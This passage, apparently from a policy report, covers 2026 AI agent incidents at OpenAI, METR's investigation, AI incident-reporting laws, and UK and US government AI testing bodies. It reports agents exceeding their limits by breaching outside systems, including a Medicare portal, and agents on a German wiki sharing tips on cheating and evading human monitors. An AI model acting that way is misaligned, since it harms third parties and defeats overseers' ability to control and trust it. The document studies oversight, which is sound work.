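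OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search its old records. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told nobody in Australia for another four weeks, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips on 10 September, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until 19 September. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything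 without mutual agreement, so a victim may want to delay publication as much as the developer does.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so a system that relies on victims to report incidents might have missed it.

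By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents with its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search reached back to November 2025. The review covered billions of agent runs, but researchers cannot calculate an accident rate from these figures. They would need the number of incidents, rather than the number of organisations notified, and the number of runs that gave an agent any way of reaching an outside system.

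Outsiders sometimes find such behaviour themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, where the agents exchanged tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. The pages were public, so the researchers needed no help from OpenAI to study them. OpenAI had known about the case for weeks without disclosing it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. When OpenAI responded, it said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI.

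### What the outside investigators could see

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the closest thing yet to an independent crash inquiry for AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. It agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any cooperation between agents and, at OpenAI's request, the role of the test itself.

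The investigators received copies of the agents' messages and full transcripts of their actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. At first, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will contain too many agents that attacked and too few that held back. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, some of which were also in the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. From the results, it estimated that the transcripts held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

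METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions other than what is noted in the report.

The more serious limit was the choice of questions. METR could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how the company had responded. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The investigation therefore explained the agents' conduct far better than the company's. For sociotechnical research, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue is one of the most interesting parts of the incident. Researchers would want to know what the staff on call knew, and whether stopping the test would have had any bad consequences for them. OpenAI's report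 covers the decision in one sentence. An air accident investigator would interview the people who made it, and an embedded evaluator with broad enough access might do the same.

The Decoder reports that METR recommends later investigations go further, by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI's technical report and METR's report came out 44 days after the last attack on Hugging Face, so there is a trade-off between speed and depth. A short first report followed by a full inquiry would provide both, but only if the company lets the investigators come back or a law requires it to.

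### The reporting duties

Several governments have or plan rules on reporting AI incidents. The table compares these rules, as they stood in November 2026, with the crash order.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Crashes with an automated system engaged shortly before | Five days if serious; monthly for minor crashes of automated driving systems | Individual reports, with some fields withheld |
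| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly reports by a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No individual reports as a rule |
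| Australia's planned law | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Undecided | Undecided |

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

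California's law defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which Fortune (2026) gives a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Neither breach came close to that threshold. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Pho (2026), the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

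Even a broader definition would have had limited effect on the Medicare case. A fifteen-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia, but the report would have gone to an office in California. The fifteen days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, which took OpenAI about eight weeks. A deadline needs to come with a duty to search for incidents, because otherwise a developer that never searched its logs would never have to report anything.

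OpenAI has proposed something close to this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training and testing. The monitoring would look for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare one, but not the German wiki, which anybody could edit.

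The European rules have a similar gap. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits none of these categories neatly. The AI Act contains a separate duty for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

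In Australia, companies can still decide whether to notify anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce one in 2027, along with a regulator that can test models itself.

### Protection for employees

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has not reported an incident. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the act, and lets those employees sue if they are punished. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns.

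SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must report their concern to public authorities or to particular people within the company. An engineer who merely came across the agents' messages might not qualify, and a safety researcher who went to a university or a journalist would not. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs for communicating with outside evaluators, which SB 53 does not obviously protect either. Other employment laws may help in some of these cases. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

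### Will researchers get usable data?

Researchers will get some documents about AI incidents, but nothing like the table of automated vehicle crashes. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. There are only a few frontier developers, so keeping them anonymous will probably mean leaving out the model, the task and the circumstances. A researcher could learn, for example, that California received six reports in a year, but not whether any of them involved the same fault.

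The published safety frameworks may prove more useful, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct without needing incident data. For example, in February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

Public databases fill part of the gap. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a typical entry, in which software classified a news article as an "AI incident" and wrote the explanation. Such entries help researchers find cases, but they depend on what journalists notice, so they cannot show how common a fault is, and the Medicare breach could not have appeared in such a database before late September.

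A useful incident record would briefly list the model version, the kind of task, the tools the agent could use and the safeguards that were switched on. It would also give the harm, the dates of the event and its discovery, and who discovered it. Companies could provide this without publishing their attack methods or customers' data. Each developer would separately report how many hours its agents had worked with access to outside systems. Researchers could then compare models and see whether companies were detecting incidents sooner. Logging these facts as they went would also spare developers some searching through old records later.

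### Does publicity discourage candour?

Companies can argue that publishing incidents punishes honest developers. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one, and reporting them could bring lawsuits and bad press. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. When investigators depend on companies to invite them back, the companies' fear of publicity can soften a report even if they remove nothing from it.

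Aviation offers the best evidence that confidentiality can help. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Confidentiality encourages people to report near misses that nobody would otherwise know about. It was never meant to let an airline hide a crash. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and separate investigators with legal powers examine accidents and publish their reports.

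In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI disclosed its role fastest when Hugging Face had already gone public. It kept quiet for weeks about the wiki and the Medicare portal, which nobody else had made public. These cases do not suggest that OpenAI was more candid when there was no publicity, though two or three cases from one company prove little, and OpenAI was also dealing with several investigations at once. Still, publicity was probably not the main obstacle, because OpenAI was also slow to warn Services Australia, which it could have done privately.

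A sensible law could therefore require companies to report breaches of other people's systems to the victim at once, and to a public register after a short delay for repairs. Near misses inside a company could go to a confidential body that publishes them without names. Australia may adopt part of this approach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties.

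Governments would have to accept publicity as well. On 10 November, Australia released the 18 recommendations of its review into the Medicare breach but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). So researchers must work out from leaked and tabled emails why the warning took nine days to reach the people in charge.

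## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute: a public body with access, money and participants

A government can also employ its own researchers, so it doesn't have to wait for a company's report or an outside study. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it does research and advises ministers but does not regulate.

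In June 2026 the AI Security Institute said its budget was £66 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for grants, and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Developers let it test leading models before release and gave it some insight into how they build the models. The October 2026 budget promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American equivalent gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

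The institute has had the time, money and participants that many of Bo and colleagues' respondents lacked. It has run some of the largest experiments so far on how AI influences opinion.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Testing whether a chatbot changes people's minds requires human participants, because the effect depends on the people and no benchmark can measure it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 76,977 adults in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Five of the ten authors worked at the institute, two of whom also held posts at Oxford, and the other five worked at universities. *Science* published the study later that year.

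Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a language model for up to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The model had instructions to argue for one side. A control group had no such conversation. Over three experiments, the team tested 19 models, 707 political issues and eight styles of argument. On average across these versions, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

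Tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, made little difference in the experiments. Models given a participant's initial opinion, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, were only 0.43 points more persuasive. Larger models did better, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Further training after that, and the instructions a model received, could matter more than size. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a bigger gain than storytelling or any other style produced.

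The team also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This increased a small Llama model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Testing the leading models before release would not catch this risk, because anyone can download a small open model, though they would still need thousands of conversations with measured effects to train the reward model.

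More persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the team told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehood was not what persuaded people. A language model checked the claims, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

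### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In a second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could out-persuade skilled human persuaders. They released the paper as a preprint in June 2026 and have since revised it. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The debaters chose the ten political issues that everyone argued about. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

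| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

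The last row measures AI's lead within that experiment alone, while the other rows use an average across experiments. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is stronger evidence than the first study had, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. But participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, so the experiment does not isolate information as the cause.

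In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control group. Canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, the team went back to 2,782 participants from the political experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the first study, by contrast, roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Nobody has yet tested the effect of weekly conversations instead of a single one, though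 many chatbot users could have them.

The setting also favoured the AI in some ways. The exchanges took place in writing between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. The participants were also paid, whereas a person scrolling on a phone may not spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

### Which parts needed a government

This research relied little on early access to models. Both studies used commercial products or models that anyone can download, and the reward model ran through OpenAI's ordinary paid service for adapting its models. The participants came from Prolific, a recruitment company that academics also use. Oxford's ethics committee and the institute's own review board approved both studies. Academic teams had already compared chatbots with ordinary online workers.

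A university would have struggled most with the scale. The 2025 study covered more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, averaging nine minutes each. At £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 study, participants' time in conversation alone would cost about £164,000. The canvassers in that later study earned £140 an hour, so their 1,995 conversations cost roughly £56,000 at typical lengths, excluding time spent waiting for a partner. These sums are high for one university project but not unaffordable.

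The money made some of the findings possible. With tens of thousands of participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate the benefit of personalisation at between 0.22 and 0.64 points. A similar trial with 1,000 people would have had a margin of error of almost 2 points either way, too wide to distinguish a small benefit from none. The team also used Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The institute's engineers helped with the live platform that paired participants with debaters and canvassers.

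The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the institute's researchers believed the two were the same size. Something in OpenAI's later training probably caused the difference. OpenAI could have identified the cause, but the researchers could not see what the company had changed. They also had to rely on outside estimates of the commercial models' sizes. Their experiments could not show how often ChatGPT or Grok shifts political views in ordinary use. To learn that, they would need users' conversations, as in research on mental health, and the institute does not list these among the things it gets from developers.

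Government sponsorship makes research less open. The 2026 team published its data and 24 sample conversations, but the institute's policy is not to share the remaining transcripts with third parties. There are two good reasons for this. The transcripts often contain personal information, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. The second reason applies especially to this research, because the first study showed how to do it. But the policy also means that other researchers cannot read most of the conversations to look for a different explanation of the AI's advantage.

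### Grants for systemic safety

The institute also funds other researchers through its Systemic Safety Grants Programme, which deals with harm that depends on the institutions and infrastructure around a model. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the institute writes that this work draws on sociotechnical research, and cites the framework by Weidinger and colleagues.

The programme started with £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The institute ran it with two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the institute announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for independent research on protecting critical infrastructure and social systems. It gave financial markets, healthcare and transport as examples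 of areas where AI could cause serious disruption.

A grant of £200,000 might pay for one or two researchers for about a year. That is enough for a prototype or a first dataset, but it would not have covered the 2025 persuasion study. The institute expected the projects to be exploratory and planned to invite bids for larger ones later (AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*). Until larger projects produce results, the programme is better evidence of what the institute wanted to learn than of what such funding can achieve.

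The institute has put more money into alignment. In February 2026 it announced 60 alignment projects. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports total funding of £27 million and over 800 applications. The average alignment grant would then be £450,000, more than twice the maximum grant for systemic safety. The alignment programme includes economics and cognitive science, so some of its projects may also study people and institutions.

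### Access that others can withdraw

The institute gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. This became a problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

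Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic launched more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a change in American policy that Narayan had lobbied for. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said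 that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

British law gives the institute no right to access a model. The government once planned to change this in part. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. In March 2025 a minister still spoke of an ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By July, when an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, the same minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's update on AI policy in September 2026 listed no bill on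 frontier AI.

The government's position makes sense for hiring software or a hospital's chatbot, whose risks depend on the setting, but it does not help with a model that only its developer has used so far. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims and stop a release. At the end of that month, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's help (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

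A statute would work against a company that refused access, since Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there. It would help much less if the American government ordered a company to keep a model in the United States, because a British regulator could block the model's sale in Britain but could not test the model.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not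 focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. The government argues that a small expert body should concentrate on the most serious dangers, which few others have the skills or clearance to work on.

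Critics thought the rebranded institute had narrowed its focus. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes The Register's summary that people could enjoy "biased, racist AI" as long as they did not use it for terrorism or sex crimes. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the closer ties with defence. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), it argues that using frontier models for national security carries significant risks because the models have security weaknesses. The UK institute may find it awkward to study those risks in public while working alongside the Ministry of Defence.

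The evidence since then supports each side on different subjects. Research on influence continued. The first persuasion study collected data from December 2024 to May 2025, both before and after the change of name, and the second began eight months after the change. The institute still listed "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas in June 2026, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on societal impacts. These subjects fit a security agenda because a hostile state or a fraudster could use a persuasive chatbot.

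Bias fits the institute's remit less easily, and its list of example research areas does not mention it. The government can argue that equality law already covers discrimination and that other regulators enforce it. But the Tony Blair Institute, which generally favours wider use of AI, found that many of those regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise, so concerns about algorithmic bias go partly unaddressed. The AI Security Institute could pay for a serious test of hiring software in real workplaces, with better data than New York's audits had, but ministers have told it to concentrate on other things.

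### Closeness to the developers

The institute says it collaborates with AI companies and supports their decisions about safety. This collaboration gives it information that no university gets, but also leaves it, like METR, dependent on companies to invite it back. Nothing in the refusals of September 2026 suggests that a company was punishing the institute for its findings.

Personal and commercial ties add to the concern. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. As with METR, people with the right skills and no such history would be hard to find. The government also wants help from the companies. It announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic uses of AI on the day it renamed the institute.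 In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms promised a new government laboratory on biological threats £200 million in credits for their models (TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’ AI Biosecurity Lab*). The laboratory is separate from the institute, but both depend on the government, which has reason to stay on good terms with the companies donating the credits.

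The persuasion research gives some reassurance that the institute will publish unflattering results about companies' models. Hackenburg and colleagues named the models they tested in 2025, and reported that more than 30% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in one experiment were inaccurate. But the models were already public, so no company could have prevented this by withholding access. Publishing an equally unflattering result about an unreleased model would be a harder test.

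Parliament is supposed to oversee the institute but has had difficulty getting a meeting with it. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July for a meeting and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The committee later proposed a regulator, which would relieve some of the pressure on the institute because a company that disliked the institute's findings would still have to submit its next model to someone.

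## The United States: a federal testing programme, a changed institute and cancelled grants

The American government has also tested AI systems and paid for research on them. By the end of 2024, the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, was testing leading models for dangerous abilities. A separate NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), was trying to measure what happens when ordinary people use an AI application. Universities mostly relied on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The institute and the NSF both changed their priorities in 2025, and ARIA never grew as large as planned.

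### How ARIA tests an application

NIST launched ARIA in May 2024. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) cites Weidinger and colleagues for the problem ARIA was meant to solve: existing tests did not estimate how an application would fail or succeed in real use. ARIA therefore tests each application at three levels. In model testing, scripts send it a fixed set of prompts to check that it does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would and then fill in a questionnaire. Trained assessors read the conversations from all three levels and label what went wrong.

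Testing one application at all three levels can show whether a weakness that attackers find also affects ordinary users, and whether those users notice. Developers take part voluntarily and give NIST access to their applications. The results do not count as certification.

The pilot used three harmless tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk.

| Task | What the application should do | Risk it stands for | Example of a failure |
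|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private or dangerous information | Revealing how the series ends |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that suits the user's diet | Worse performance for some groups of users | A recipe with an ingredient the user is allergic to |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel information | Confident false statements | A three-hour flight from Los Angeles to Sydney |

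Stand-ins let NIST study how an application protects secrets without exposing anyone's personal data, and NIST can reuse the same test for years. But the stand-ins differ from the real risks. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may try much harder than a tester who wants to know how a sitcom ends. The Meal Planner is an especially loose substitute for a test of bias, because an application could respect every allergy it is told about and still give worse answers to people who write in a dialect.

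### What the pilot found

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot. The plan was for hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot collected the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

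They also explain the scoring, which turns every label and questionnaire answer into a number from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). NIST first combines the answers to each question, then the questions within each group of people, and then the groups within each testing level. For example, the travel application's red-teaming score of 2.88 is the average of 3.52 from the assessors' labels and 2.24 from the red teamers' own opinions. The overall score is the worst of the three levels' scores. Readers can trace a high score back to individual questions. This matters because one number is "often insufficient" to describe such a complex system, as Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

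In its full report on the pilot, NIST (2025) gives scores for three of the applications:

| Level | Travel (Pathfinder) | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner shows why it helps to test at more than one level. A tester who had only run the scripted prompts would have called it risky, while the people who used it were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations. The users may have missed faults that the assessors noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The third explanation is easy to believe, since almost all eight prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One complained that a recipe lacked cheese,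 which makes little sense unless the application remembers the recipe.

The overall score also depends heavily on NIST's decision to use the worst of the three levels. Averaging them would have given the meal planner about 4.2 instead of 6.3. NIST's choice is cautious, but it lets a few odd prompts determine the score.

The scores for superfluous information in the score table look unreliable. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Applications with different tasks are unlikely to match this closely. Two annotators made all 65 annotations in that category, so the scores probably reflect how NIST collected or combined the labels more than how the applications behaved.

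Assessors also found it hard to judge whether an application had broken its rules, and could not decide in 111 of 741 judgements. In a smaller set of calibrated judgements, they found a violation in 49 of 267, or 18%. The pilot included people who were trying to cause violations, so the 18% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

NIST warns against using the scores to rank the applications, which did different tasks. Greenberg and colleagues add that the method does not yet measure the uncertainty in its results, which must be large with only 19 field testers. The pilot is better evidence that NIST can run such a test than it is about any of the applications. Field testers answered questions after a single session, so the pilot could not detect harm that builds up over months.

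### Did ARIA continue?

ARIA continued, at least as a method, after the change of government in January 2025. The pilot report appeared in November 2025, and NIST's *Search Publications by* lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, which sets out the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. But NIST does not appear to have run the full evaluation that was meant to follow the pilot. In June 2026, the programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the pilot.

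*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST published in August, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests of an AI system's real-world impact. A hospital could use it to check a chatbot before giving it to patients. However, NIST would supply only the instructions. Someone else would have to find the money and the testers, and nobody would have to publish the results. ARIA as first planned had the advantage that a public body would recruit thousands of users itself and share the data with the participants.

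*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a related red-teaming event that the non-profit Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed American government partner ran at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. The testers attacked systems from four developers and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide. In August 2025, Wired reported that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had written a report on the exercise but never published it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that officials had feared a clash with the incoming administration. If that account is right, political caution, rather than a lack of access, testers or results, kept the official findings from the public.

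### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. With its British counterpart, it tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. So the American institute was already concentrating on dangerous capabilities before Donald Trump returned to office, and it had produced little research on how people use chatbots.

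Its consortium of outside partners had a wider brief. In March 2025, Wired reported that the institute had sent members a new research agreement. The institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth. It had also mentioned tools to trace and label synthetic content, which the new version left out.

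The change of wording does not prove that any particular study stopped. Members could still fund such research themselves, and a team that measures how a model treats conservatives and liberals may use much the same methods as one that compares its treatment of men and women. But partners could see from the new agreement which findings the institute wanted, and researchers who depend on federal cooperation have reason to take that into account.

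In June 2025 the Department of Commerce announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a move away from regulation. In autumn 2026, after Trump had begun to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order told federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keyword searches for federal research will have to include both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence".

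### What the institute does now

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the institute's mandate. The institute is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and assesses national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of rival countries, looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones, and represents the United States against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. The mandate does not mention discrimination, mental health or other effects on users.

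CAISI's access to models has grown. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing and joint research, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new priorities. All these agreements are voluntary. Federal bills on outside verification could add to them, but none had become law by October.

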